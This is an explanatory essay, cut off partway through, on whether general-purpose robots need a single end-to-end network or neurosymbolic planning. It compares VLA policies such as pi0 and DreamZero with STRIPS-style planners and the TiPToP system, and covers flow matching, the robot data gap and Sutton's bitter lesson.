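# Must embodied general intelligence be a single end-to-end network? The case for neurosymbolic robots

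## What does it mean to say that a robot's intelligence is end-to-end, modular or neurosymbolic?

A robot needs software that turns sensor data into movement. One approach is to train a single large neural network to turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Another is to combine separate parts, such as one that locates objects, one that plans a sequence of actions and one that moves the arm. In some of these systems, the plan is written in explicit symbols that a person can read and a program can check. Researchers disagree about which approach will lead to general-purpose robots, and their debate is harder to follow because "end-to-end", "neurosymbolic" and especially "monolithic" each have several meanings.

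Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, define embodied general intelligence, or embodied AGI, as embodied AI that interacts in a human-like way and performs diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world as proficiently as a person. They grade progress on five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. A level 1 robot does one job, such as grasping. A level 2 robot breaks an instruction into steps but draws those steps from a fixed library of skills. A level 5 robot is an all-purpose machine. In May 2025 they placed the state of the art between levels 1 and 2. The definition concerns performance and allows any internal design, but on this scale a planner with a fixed set of skills stays at level 2 however well it plans.

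There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the top of the scale. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that general intelligence requires sensorimotor engagement with a physical or virtual environment, but concede that recognising AGI would probably come down to a subjective consensus among prominent people.

### Policies, modules and symbols

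*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm told to serve peanut butter crackers on each of two trays. Other snacks lie on the table, and a soda can stands too close to one packet of crackers for the gripper to grasp the packet. Even with only the blocked packet and one tray, the robot would have to move the can first, although the instruction does not mention it.

Whatever software does this job is a policy, a rule that turns observations and an instruction into actions. Shen and colleagues write it as

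*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *q*ₜ | *L*)

where *o*ₜ stands for the camera images at time *t*, *q*ₜ for the positions of the robot's joints, *L* for the instruction and *a*ₜ for the action. Very different designs fit this formula, which is what makes it possible to give them the same task and compare the results. They differ in what is inside π.

In an end-to-end policy, π is one trained network. During training, a computer measures the error in the network's final output, works out how much each weight contributed to that error (the gradient) and adjusts all the weights together. No engineer assigns a layer to represent the can. If the network has learned to clear obstacles, that skill is stored somewhere in its millions or billions of weights. The end-to-end policy that Shen and colleagues used for comparison, π0.5-DROID, runs 15 times a second and outputs joint velocities and gripper commands in chunks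 of 15 actions. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), an end-to-end policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and then trained on robot data.

A modular system divides π into separately built parts, or modules, which pass defined outputs to one another. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a notation for the most common division. A planning layer computes *A*_plan = *f*_plan(*o*, *l*) from observations and language, and an action layer computes *A*_action = *f*_act(*o*, *l* | *A*_plan). The plan is optional, and without it the second formula describes an end-to-end policy. A system that uses a plan has two modules, both of which may be neural networks. The plan can be, for example, a list of steps, a program, a set of geometric constraints or a map of places worth grasping.

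A neurosymbolic system is one in which learned networks work with symbols, and a program manipulates those symbols by rule. A symbol here is a discrete token that stands for an object or a relation. The basic unit is the predicate, a true-or-false statement about objects, such as On(crackers, tray). The classic account of how to plan with predicates comes from Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note on a planning program for a mobile robot. STRIPS represents the world as a set of logical statements and each available action as an operator. An operator has a name, preconditions (what must be true before the action) and effects, which consist of statements to add to the world model and statements to delete from it. A simplified set for the crackers would look like this:

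| Operator | Preconditions | Statements added | Statements deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoveAside(can, crackers) | HandEmpty, Blocks(can, crackers) | Clear(crackers) | Blocks(can, crackers) |
| Pick(crackers) | HandEmpty, Clear(crackers) | Holding(crackers) | HandEmpty |
| Place(crackers, tray) | Holding(crackers) | On(crackers, tray), HandEmpty | Holding(crackers) |

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of operators leading from the present state to the goal. STRIPS finds a difference between the two, picks an operator that would reduce it, and treats that operator's preconditions as a new, smaller problem. For example, the goal On(crackers, tray) calls for Place, which requires Holding(crackers). Pick would achieve that but requires Clear(crackers). MoveAside achieves Clear(crackers), and its preconditions already hold. The plan is therefore MoveAside, Pick, then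 Place, and the robot didn't need to be shown an example of a can in front of a packet to find it.

Two conventions in Nilsson and Fikes's 1970 note still matter. First, every statement that an operator does not mention stays true, so the planner does not have to prove after each step that the tray is where it was. But the plan is wrong whenever the world changes in a way the operator leaves out, for instance if the can knocks the tray as it moves. Second, operators are separate from the routines they describe. The planner applies operators to a model, and the routines move the motors. Roboticists now usually call the routines skills, which may be hand-written or learned controllers, and write the operators in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

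Symbols alone cannot determine whether the robot's fingers will fit around the packet, so task and motion planning (TAMP) searches for the symbolic steps, grasps, placements and paths together. Shen and colleagues' robot has no Blocks predicate. Instead, it rejects the short plan because every grasp on the packet would collide with the can, then tries a longer plan that moves the can first.

Outside robotics, the word "neurosymbolic" is used more broadly. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, from November 2025, applies it to AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad mathematics whose network learned from problems that a symbolic language generated. The article also covers a quite different arrangement by Jiayuan Mao, who uses a network to recognise objects and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind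 the green one. By her account, a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on that task, and her hybrid needs a tenth as many. Sridharan (2025), in *Back to the Future of Integrated Robot Systems*, complains that in much of the neurosymbolic literature the symbols merely guide the learning of a deep network. A robot that uses symbols only in training has an end-to-end policy at run time, even if its designers call it neurosymbolic.

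### Three senses of "monolithic"

People who predict that advanced AI will be monolithic usually mean that its abilities will be contained in one network, with no separately built parts that anyone can inspect. This description treats three different properties as one.

A system can be trained as a whole, so that gradients from the final error reach every part. It can be built as a single network rather than several programs. It can also be opaque at run time, with no explicit intermediate state, such as a list of objects or a next step, that a person or program can read.

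A typical VLA has all three properties, but a system can have some without the others. Engineers can freeze the vision-language part of a network and train only the layers that produce actions. The result is a single network that was not trained as a whole on the robot's task. World action models (WAMs), which predict future video and robot actions together, are also single networks, yet Shen and colleagues count the predicted video as interpretable. A person could watch it and notice that the can does not move. Conversely, two separately built networks can exchange a string of numbers that no one can interpret, which makes the system modular but opaque. Joint training is also compatible with logic. The *Scientific American* article describes logic tensor networks, which give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Gradients can pass through these values because they vary smoothly.

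Four designs cover most of the robots in dispute. On the crackers task, a single VLA moves the arm directly. In the second design, a neural planner might give a neural controller the instruction "move the can aside". In the third, a symbolic planner produces the chain of operators in the table above and calls a learned skill for each. In the fourth, code-as-policy, a language model receives a list of perception and motion functions and writes a short program that calls them. The program might include a line that checks whether anything is in front of the packet.

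| Design | Trained as one? | Built as one? | Opaque at run time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single VLA | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Neural planner above a neural controller | Sometimes | No | Depends on what passes between them: a sentence is readable, a vector is not |
| Symbolic planner above learned skills | Usually not | No | Not in its plan; yes inside each skill |
| Language model that writes robot code | No | No | Not in its program; yes in how the model arrived at it |

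In this terminology, the second design is modular but not neurosymbolic. Its planner outputs words, which are discrete tokens, but these go into another network as input, and no program manipulates them by rule. Code-as-policy is neurosymbolic because an interpreter executes the program line by line.

The last column may make hybrids look better than they are. In Shen and colleagues' system, a vision-language model reads the instruction and writes the symbolic goal. Anyone can read that goal, so a person can catch the mistake if the model has picked the wrong snack, but the reason for the mistake is as obscure as it would be in a VLA. "End-to-end" systems also involve human design, since, as Sridharan points out, their engineers put a good deal of knowledge about the task and its setting into them.

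### From Shakey to learned policies

STRIPS was the planner for Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed from 1966 to 1972. According to the Computer History Museum's *Shakey* page, Shakey was the first mobile robot to reason about its actions, and it could act on instructions such as "push the block off the platform". *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's technical reports, divides the system into five levels. The lowest level was the vehicle and its radio link to the computer. The second was low-level actions such as ROLL and TILT, and the third was packaged routines such as PUSH and GO TO, which included some error correction. STRIPS was the fourth level and combined the routines into plans. The fifth was a program called PLANEX, which ran each plan and monitored its progress. The routines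 read and modified a shared model of the world, which Nilsson calls the heart of the software.

Shakey's world model could stay accurate because the team had simplified the robot's surroundings. They painted the blocks a uniform red, grey or white, used lighting that nearly eliminated shadows, and chose floor tiles without visible markings. They had also decided at the outset not to do extensive research on visual pattern recognition, on the reasonable ground that it could be done separately. They judged that they had taken a very small first step towards general vision. Shakey showed that a robot can plan with symbols once it has them, but left open how to get accurate symbols from an ordinary room.

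The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a more radical conclusion in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), where he proposed giving up the chain of information-processing units that pass representations to one another. His mobile robots consisted of parallel "activity producers", each of which connected perception directly to action and interacted little with the others. He reported that the robots ran unsupervised in standard offices. A later historical survey with the same main title quotes his remark that critics often took him to want no representation at all. His robots were thoroughly modular but lacked a central store of symbols. His objection is sometimes used to support end-to-end learning, whose advocates share his distrust of an explicit world model.

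Learning then changed both the action and planning layers. In the early 2010s, neural networks overtook symbolic systems across much of AI. At the action layer, Song and colleagues credit the recent progress to deep networks that map images to movement, imitation learning (copying demonstrations), reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) and, lately, large models pretrained on varied robot and internet data. At the planning layer, researchers first trained networks to translate observations into symbolic states and goals, then turned to language models. SayCan, an early example, used a language model to help choose the next skill from a fixed list, based on how relevant each skill was to the instruction and how feasible it was in the scene. Code as Policies used a language model to write the robot's program.

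In 2025 Wang and Sun described two mainstream approaches, "end-to-end" and "plan-and-act". The second includes both planners that output code and planners that output ordinary sentences, so only part of it is neurosymbolic. The symbolic robots of the 2020s differ from Shakey mainly in where their symbols come from, since large pretrained networks now supply much of the perception that the SRI team had to arrange by hand.

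### What the two sides disagree about

The case for neurosymbolic robots contains three claims, and evidence for one of them can do very little for the next.

1. Hybrids compete with end-to-end policies on some tasks today. A fair test on the same tasks can confirm or refute this.
2. Hybrids will keep competing as networks, data sets and computers grow. No single test can show it, because a lead in 2026 is compatible with a steep trend in the other direction.
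3. General intelligence need not be an undifferentiated network. As a bare statement of possibility this is hard to deny and commits nobody to much. In its stronger form it holds that a system with separate, readable parts could get all the way to embodied AGI, including jobs for which nobody has written an operator.

Even the strong form of claim 3 is not a forecast, because a hybrid could be capable of general intelligence and developers could still choose a single network that is cheaper to build.

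Researchers' positions do not correspond neatly to these claims, and several researchers are talking more about AI in general than about robots. Richard Sutton, who argued in his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson" that methods exploiting data and computation outdo hand-built knowledge, thinks adding a symbolic element is probably a mistake. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when the *Scientific American* article appeared, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known advocate of neurosymbolic AI, believes events are proving him right. Mao hopes systems will eventually invent their own symbols. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, who co-wrote TiPToP, considers the quarrel a distraction and will use anything that improves her robots. Shen and colleagues as a group regard planning and end-to-end policies as complementary,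 and suggest using the policies as skills within a planning system.

Sridharan wants deep networks to be one tool among many in a robot's architecture. In a later essay, *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, Sridharan also mentions a related "models vs. data" debate among leading roboticists, over how much to rely on engineered or simulated models rather than using data directly. This debate overlaps with the dispute about symbols but is distinct from it, since roboticists can use a physics simulator solely to produce training data for an end-to-end policy.

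In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought a large amount of symbolic AI would be necessary.

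## How does an end-to-end robot policy work, and why might it win?

An end-to-end policy puts the minority view in that survey into practice. *Robot Learning* (2025), a tutorial on Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, describes frontier research as moving towards methods that rely more on data and computation than on human expertise and modelling. The running example here is the π0 family of VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence. It includes π0.5-DROID, the policy that Shen and colleagues compared with their planner.

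### From camera images to a burst of movement

Sergey Levine, who co-founded Physical Intelligence and teaches at Berkeley, explained the design on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, in the episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. The company started from Gemma, Google's open-weight language model. A vision encoder lets the model take in images, and an additional set of weights, called the "action expert", produces the movements.

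Suppose the robot has to put the crackers on the tray. The vision encoder divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a vector. The instruction also becomes a row of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and a small extra layer converts the joint positions into the same format. These vectors, called tokens, then pass through the backbone, which is the large pretrained part of the network. Each layer of the backbone lets tokens draw information from one another. Information from a patch showing the red packet can then combine with information from the word "crackers", even though no program has labelled the packet.

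The backbone may write out an intermediate step before the robot moves. For example, when π0 is told to clean the kitchen, it can first produce a phrase about picking up a dish. The action expert then uses the backbone's internal state to generate a chunk, a short sequence of motor commands. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again. This is closed-loop execution because each new chunk depends on what the cameras now show.

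Patel put the model's reaction time at about 100 milliseconds, its memory at one second and its size at a couple of billion weights. A second of memory is enough to fold a shirt because the robot can see from the half-folded shirt what remains to be done. It would not be enough to keep count of the packets the robot had put in a closed box. Levine agreed that more memory would help, but thinks physical skill has to come first.

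He calls π0's action expert a separate module because movements are continuous and come at a high rate. But π0 as a whole is still an end-to-end transformer, so it is not a modular system in the sense used here.

### The two losses

Most of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands. In this form of imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

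ℒ_imitation(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(*A*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *q*ₜ, *L*) ]

As before, *o*ₜ, *q*ₜ and *L* are the images, joint positions and instruction. *A*ₜ is the chunk of actions that the person performed from time *t* onwards, and θ is the network's weights. The policy π_θ is now a probability distribution over chunks, so π_θ(*A*ₜ | …) is the probability it gives to what the person did. E is the average over all recorded moments. The loss falls as the network gives the demonstrated actions higher probability.

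A simple way to apply this is to have the network output one chunk and penalise its squared distance from the demonstrated chunk. This goes wrong when there are two good ways to act. If half the demonstrators steer the gripper 10 centimetres to the left of the can and half steer it 10 centimetres to the right, the output with the smallest average squared error is the midpoint, and the gripper hits the can.

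The π0 models avoid this averaging with flow matching, a method that learns to turn random noise into a plausible chunk. In training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk *A*ₜ, draws random noise ε of the same shape, and blends them:

*X*_τ = τ*A*ₜ + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network sees the blend and has to estimate the direction from the noise to the demonstration:

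ℒ_flow(θ) = E[ ‖ v_θ(*X*_τ, τ, *o*ₜ, *q*ₜ, *L*) − (*A*ₜ − ε) ‖² ]

Here v_θ is the network's estimate, *A*ₜ − ε is the correct direction, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences between them. The average E now also covers different draws of noise and different values of τ. (Some papers reverse the signs or let τ run the other way.)

When the robot is working there is no demonstration to blend in. The action expert starts from noise and repeatedly applies

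*X*_{τ+δ} = *X*_τ + δ · v_θ(*X*_τ, τ, *o*ₜ, *q*ₜ, *L*)

where δ is the step size. With δ = 0.1, ten steps lead from noise to a finished chunk. In the example of the can, noise that starts slightly to the left ends up as a path on the left, and noise that starts on the right ends up on the right. The network still computes averages, but many small ones along the way, and the path can commit to one side.

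Neither loss measures whether the robot completes the task. A network that copies its demonstrators closely but then drops the packet still has a low loss, which is one reason developers want to add reinforcement learning afterwards.

### What a world action model adds

A VLA inherits its knowledge from still images and text. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) argues that this knowledge covers what to do much better than how to do it. A VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it learned who she is from web data and how to move cans from robot data. But it fails to untie a shoelace if its robot data contain no examples of untying.

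Their model at NVIDIA, DreamZero, starts from a network that learned to generate video from web footage. It has 14 billion weights. With *h* for all camera frames so far, *O* for the coming frames and *A* for the coming actions, its joint prediction of video and actions splits into two factors:

*p*(*O*, *A* | *h*, *q*ₜ, *L*) = *p*(*O* | *h*, *q*ₜ, *L*) × *p*(*A* | *h*, *O*, *q*ₜ)

The first factor, video prediction, estimates how the scene will look given the instruction. The second, inverse dynamics, estimates which movements would produce that future. The instruction *L* does not appear in the second factor because, once the future is fixed, it adds no information about how to get there. Some earlier systems used a separate network for each factor. Ye and colleagues trained one network for both, also by flow matching, because they believed this ties the movements more closely to the predicted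 video.

After DreamZero executes a chunk, the software replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real ones so that errors in the predicted video do not carry over into the next prediction. Generating video is slow, and the NVIDIA team needed a 38-fold speed-up to produce about seven chunks a second.

Video pretraining gives the network many unlabelled examples of how things move, including cloth, liquid and hands. A robot's action data then have to teach it much less, mainly what the robot's body looks like in motion and which commands go with which movements. When Ye and colleagues showed DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, without motor commands, its performance on unseen tasks rose by more than 42% relative to its earlier level. They also adapted it to a new robot using 30 minutes of unscripted "play" data.

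Levine had doubts about video prediction before DreamZero appeared. A camera pointed out of a window records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians, and a network could use nearly all its capacity to predict the clouds. Text is easier to learn from because its writers have already selected what matters to them. He hopes that a robot with a task will learn to attend to the relevant part of the picture. DreamZero's training pairs video with actions and instructions, which is at least a step in that direction.

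### The case for scale

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Researchers in computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision built their own understanding into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and the breakthrough in each field came from general methods that could use more computation. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computation, which makes methods designed for today's machines obsolete in slightly more time than a research project takes. If robotics follows the same pattern, hand-built modules will look good at first and then be overtaken by general methods.

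Another reason end-to-end policies may win, this one specific to robots, is transfer from web data. A VLA's backbone was trained on far more examples of cups, kitchens and instructions than any robot fleet could collect. According to Levine, the ability to draw on such prior knowledge is the main thing recent AI has given robotics. Including web data in robot training helps the policies generalise.

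Another argument for end-to-end policies is that the interfaces between modules discard information. A planner that receives On(crackers, tray) has no information that the packet is hanging over the edge, unless an engineer foresaw that this would matter and added a predicate for it. In an end-to-end policy, anything the cameras capture can influence the robot's movement, and training determines what is kept. Ye and colleagues add that errors can compound from module to module, and that a modular system depends on having a library of skills. But interfaces also filter out irrelevant detail, so access to everything the cameras capture helps most when the network has enough data to learn what is irrelevant.

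There are also skills that nobody can write down. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus, who directs the lab, argued at a robotics conference in May 2025 that first-principles models cannot capture tasks such as folding laundry. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. A person can fold a shirt in front of a camera without being able to state the rule. Even *Underactuated Robotics*, MIT course notes on the mathematics of control, acknowledges that cloning human demonstrations can beat its best methods on some problems, though it suggests that those problems may be more about understanding the world than about dynamics.

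Reinforcement learning could let robots outperform the people who demonstrate tasks to them. In September 2025 Patel observed that the company's models had so far learned only by imitation. Levine replied that this was deliberate, because trial and error takes far too long for a robot that knows nothing. An Understanding AI article also recommends human examples as one of the best ways to give a robot basic competence before it practises. Two of Levine's colleagues, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that deployment exposes limits that benchmarks miss. If so, most of the experience worth learning from will come from robots at work.

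The most ambitious hope is that end-to-end policies will combine skills in ways no one demonstrated. Levine compares this to a language model that can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, although people use that alphabet almost exclusively to show how single words are pronounced. His examples from robots are less clear-cut. A laundry robot accidentally picked up two T-shirts, began folding one, and threw the other back in the bin when it got in the way. It did so again whenever the team repeated the situation. Another robot set a fallen shopping bag upright. Nobody had asked for data on that, but Levine was sure somebody had picked up a bag at some point during collection. These are anecdotes from a company founder, and the second robot may have been drawing on its training data more than inventing a new behavior.

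### Does performance grow with robot data?

There is evidence that it does, but hours are a poor measure of the data's value. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on roughly 500 hours of real robot data. They report that it made more than twice the average task progress of the leading pretrained VLAs in new environments and on new tasks. For the same number of hours, varied data produced a better policy than many repetitions of the same tasks. Larger video backbones also made better predictions, and better predictions went with better actions. NVIDIA was testing its own model, but it has released the weights and evaluation code so that others can check the results.

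Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, described a related effect at the 2025 debate. His team trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples. With more demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes. Engineers had previously had to program such recoveries by hand.

A hundred times more data would not necessarily produce a general-purpose robot. Patel asked Levine why Physical Intelligence did not hire a hundred times as many operators. Levine answered that this would work for increasing the number of tasks a robot can do from 10 to 100. Making the robot robust, fast and sensible in unusual cases also requires scale, but he said his team did not yet fully know which data to scale up. This is a large admission for an advocate of learning, because whether anyone can use the robot depends on those qualities.

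### The 100,000-year gap

The case for scale is weakest on data, because no store of robot movements is comparable to the internet data available to language models. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view what a large vision-language model trains on. The largest robot data set reported at that time held about one year's worth. At the current rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years. The Robot Report contrasts his view with the expectation of Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the heads of Tesla and NVIDIA, that humanoids will perform surgery or serve as butlers within a few years.

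The figure is easy to challenge as a forecast because collection rates change. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* arrives at a similar figure, 70,000 robot-years for a data set the size of the one used to train the language model Llama 2, but points out that 70,000 robots working in parallel could collect it in a year. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the data company Scale AI says it collected over 100,000 hours of robot data in one year, or about 11 years' worth. At that rate, Goldberg's gap would take some 9,000 years to close, but if the yearly amount doubled every year, it would take about 13. The time needed therefore depends on how fast collection grows, which requires money for more robots and operators.

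The size of the data gap is also in dispute. Levine estimates that his company has one to two orders of magnitude less data than the sets used for multimodal training, whereas Goldberg's figures, which convert words and images into human viewing time, imply a gap of five. Levine also warns that raw size is a poor measure of robot data because successive moments are so alike. Neither figure shows how much data a robot needs when its backbone has already been trained on web data. Levine thinks it is more useful to ask how much data would make a robot good enough to start working and collecting more.

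Goldberg considers three ways to get data without waiting for useful robots, and sees problems with all three. Teleoperation is slow. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but manipulation depends on friction and tiny deformations, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Understanding AI describes a simulated robot that learned an awkward grip on a hammer that would probably fail in reality, partly because the simulator got friction wrong. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to recover precise finger movements from flat images soon. World action models partly avoid this last problem. DreamZero learned from video of people without anyone first converting it into finger positions, though it still needed robot data to connect images with motor commands.

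### Sporks

Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* makes a more theoretical objection to substitute data. A spork is a compromise between a spoon and a fork that does neither job well. Levine applies the term to simulators, videos of people and hand-held grippers with cameras, which are all meant to provide the benefits of large-scale training without collecting robot data on that scale.

Levine argues that substitute data help only where a behaviour that works in the substitute also works on the robot, and where the model treats the two settings as the same. As models improve, they get better at telling the settings apart, so the useful overlap shrinks. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes information it could have used on the real robot. Levine still accepts substitutes as a supplement. In the interview with Patel, he said that models get better at using simulation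 once they have a solid foundation in real data, as happened when language models began to benefit from synthetic text.

Readers' replies to the essay found some weaknesses. One called it close to a tautology, because real data is obviously the best training data, and the question is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player can learn most of the skill in drills. Another suggested that simulators might improve as fast as models' ability to tell simulation from reality, and asked for an experiment showing that more synthetic data makes a VLA worse. A third asked whether teleoperation counts as real data, since the robot learns to solve problems the way a person with a remote control would. That objection seems to me the hardest for Levine to answer as long as robots train mostly by imitation.

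World Labs claims a direct counterexample in *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026), which describes policies that trained on no real-world data and then ran for hours on physical robots. The company reconstructs a real task as an interactive simulation and varies its lighting, objects, clutter and physics thousands of times. This is a company's account of its own product. Even if it is right about the tasks it reconstructed, it leaves open whether simulation can prepare a robot for tasks nobody has reconstructed.

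### Engineering as a bridge

Goldberg's remedy is to put robots to work now and let them collect data on the job. To make them reliable enough for that, he would combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering: separate modules, geometry, physics and algorithms whose behaviour engineers can understand and often guarantee. His main example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its machines have sorted over 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data in four years. People step in when a machine drops a package, which happens a few times an hour.

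It is less clear whether such data would help a robot in a kitchen. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that homes continually present new situations, while many industrial tasks can be constrained so tightly that a small, specialised policy is enough. Robots may therefore learn least in the places where they can first be profitable. Given Ye and colleagues' result on varied data, 22 years of parcel data could be much less useful than its quantity implies. Levine also wants robots to learn on the job, but would start with a learned policy and a person nearby. While developing π0.5, his team found that once the model was competent enough, they could improve it by telling it in plain words what to do next, which is much easier than steering its arms.

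Goldberg's position supports only the first of the three claims in the case for neurosymbolic robots. He thinks engineered systems are the safest choice for the next few years but expects model-free learning to overtake them eventually, so he rejects the second claim. Engineered systems also need not be symbolic. For example, a Kalman filter, which estimates a position from noisy measurements, is designed by hand but uses no predicates.

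Others at the 2025 debate argued that models would be needed for longer. Aude Billard of EPFL in Lausanne warned that scaling data without an underlying structure would produce brittle systems, and Kaelbling said that safety-critical uses need more than trial and error. Tedrake, who argued for data, accepted that robotics would probably need both data and models. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist who used to favour planning and modules now believes that data will eventually solve robotics. The writer still expects the systems to have modules, but trained end to end and divided according to the available data rather than a designer's scheme.

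### What the bitter lesson condemns

Sutton's essay names two methods that scale with computation, search and learning. Its first example is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which used massive search and relied little on learning. Goldberg reads the essay as being about data and black-box "end-to-end" models, but it never mentions end-to-end training.

A symbolic planner uses search, which Sutton recommends, so his essay gives no reason to reject planning as such. But he warns against building in human knowledge, including "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". On(crackers, tray) is a simple way to think about objects, so his warning applies to a planner with hand-written operators.

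This combination is harder for a robot than for a chess program. The 1997 program could search because people wrote in the rules of chess, which did no harm because those rules specify completely and correctly what every move does. A robot's operators describe the effects of its actions only approximately, and a planner that searches a million sequences of them may find a plan that exploits their errors. Sutton's lesson counts most against operators written by hand. A robot that learned its own predicates and operators and then searched with them would be using both of his methods, learning and search. His doubts about adding a symbolic element are a separate opinion that the 2019 essay does not establish.

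VLAs do not fully follow the lesson either. Sutton wants agents that can discover things as people do, rather than contain what people have already discovered. A policy trained on human text and demonstrations contains many such discoveries. Reinforcement learning on the robot's own experience fits his prescription better.

His argument also rests on computation getting cheaper, but in robotics experience may be scarcer than computation. A Go program can use computing power to generate experience by playing itself, because the rules let it simulate every game perfectly. A robot cannot practise grasping a soft packet of crackers this way unless a simulator or a learned video model models the contact accurately. Until one does, cheaper chips will let developers train larger networks on the grasps they have already recorded, but will not by themselves provide new grasps to train on.

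## How does a neurosymbolic robot turn an image and an instruction into movement?

Shen and colleagues at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania built TiPToP from existing vision and grasping networks and a planner that searches for a solution once it receives the instruction. Because the system computes its movements, it needs no demonstrations from the robot it controls.

In the crackers task, the robot is an arm with a two-fingered gripper and a stereo camera on its wrist, and the instruction is "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The soda can blocks the left packet. The robot takes one pair of pictures, *o*₀, and uses it to compute the entire movement as a timed list of joint positions, joint speeds and gripper commands. It then carries out the list without taking more pictures. This is open-loop execution, unlike the closed loop of a VLA.

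### From two pictures to a list of objects

Two sets of programs process the pictures in parallel. One recovers the shape of the scene, and the other identifies the objects and interprets the instruction.

The two lenses of the camera sit a short distance *b* apart, so a nearby point shifts more between the left and right images than a distant one. If the shift is *d* pixels and the focal length of the lens is *f* pixels, the distance to the point is

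*Z* = *f* · *b* / *d*

Matching pixels between the left and right images is difficult, particularly on a shiny can that reflects something different into each lens. TiPToP does this with a network called FoundationStereo. Shen and colleagues found that the network's depth maps were cleaner than those from the camera's own software, especially on transparent, reflective and plain surfaces. When they moved the system to an arm with an infrared camera, depth estimates for reflective and transparent objects became noisier.

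The software then converts each point from the camera's coordinates to the robot's:

*p*_world = *T*_hand→world · *T*_camera→hand · *p*_camera

Each *T* is a rotation and a shift. The first *T* comes from the joint angles, and the second *T* comes from a calibration that engineers do after mounting the camera. If the calibration puts the camera a centimetre to the left of its true position, the robot will reach to the wrong place for every object.

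A second network, M2T2, takes the resulting cloud of points and proposes grasps. Each grasp specifies the gripper's position and orientation with six numbers and has a confidence score. In the crackers scene, M2T2 proposed grasps on the trays, the can and one of the two packets. For an object without proposals, the planner uses a simple rule that samples grasps from above. M2T2's grasps are not guaranteed to avoid collisions, and even a grasp with a high score can slip. Shen and colleagues found that grasping was the most common cause of failure in their trials.

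Meanwhile, the vision-language model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 receives an image and a prompt. The prompt asks for a labelled box around each relevant object, with no two names alike, and for a translation of the instruction into predicates. The original system has only one predicate to offer, On(*a*, *b*). For the crackers the model returned

*G* = On(crackers_right, tray_right) ∧ On(crackers_left, tray_left)

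where ∧ means "and". This takes some knowledge of the world, since the model has to pick out peanut butter crackers from similar snacks and read "each tray" as one packet per tray. No later stage checks the answer, so if the model had named the wrong snack, the planner would have set about serving it. The vocabulary is another limit. "Put the crackers next to the tray" has no translation into On, and Shen and colleagues had to add a predicate called Near for a benchmark with tasks of that kind.

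To combine the two sets of results, a segmentation network called SAM-2 traces each object's outline inside its box, and the software collects the points within the outline. These cover only the sides the camera can see. By default, TiPToP extends them down to the object's lowest visible point and wraps them all in the smallest convex shape that fits, called the convex hull. This is quick and usually makes the object slightly too big, which is a safe error for a packet or a can. It works badly for a banana, because the hull fills in the hollow of the curve. A slower option uses a network to predict the complete shape, which takes about 10 seconds per object. From a single viewpoint, either method can also make an object too small, and then the arm may hit a part missing from the model. Song and colleagues describe the same weakness in planning from 3D representations generally, which depends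 on an accurate reconstruction and gets worse in cluttered or changing scenes.

### The planning problem

The robot now has a list of objects with shapes, positions and possible grasps, and a goal. A symbolic planning problem has five parts, ⟨*O*, *P*, *A*, *s*₀, *G*⟩:

- *O* is the set of objects: two packets, two trays, the can, the other snacks and the table.
- *P* is the set of predicates, such as On and HandEmpty.
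- *A* is the set of operators.
- *s*₀ is the initial state, which lists the statements that are true at the start.
- *G* is the goal, a list of statements that must be true at the end.

As in STRIPS, each action *a*ᵢ deletes some statements and adds others:

*s*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ₋₁ − del(*a*ᵢ)) ∪ add(*a*ᵢ)

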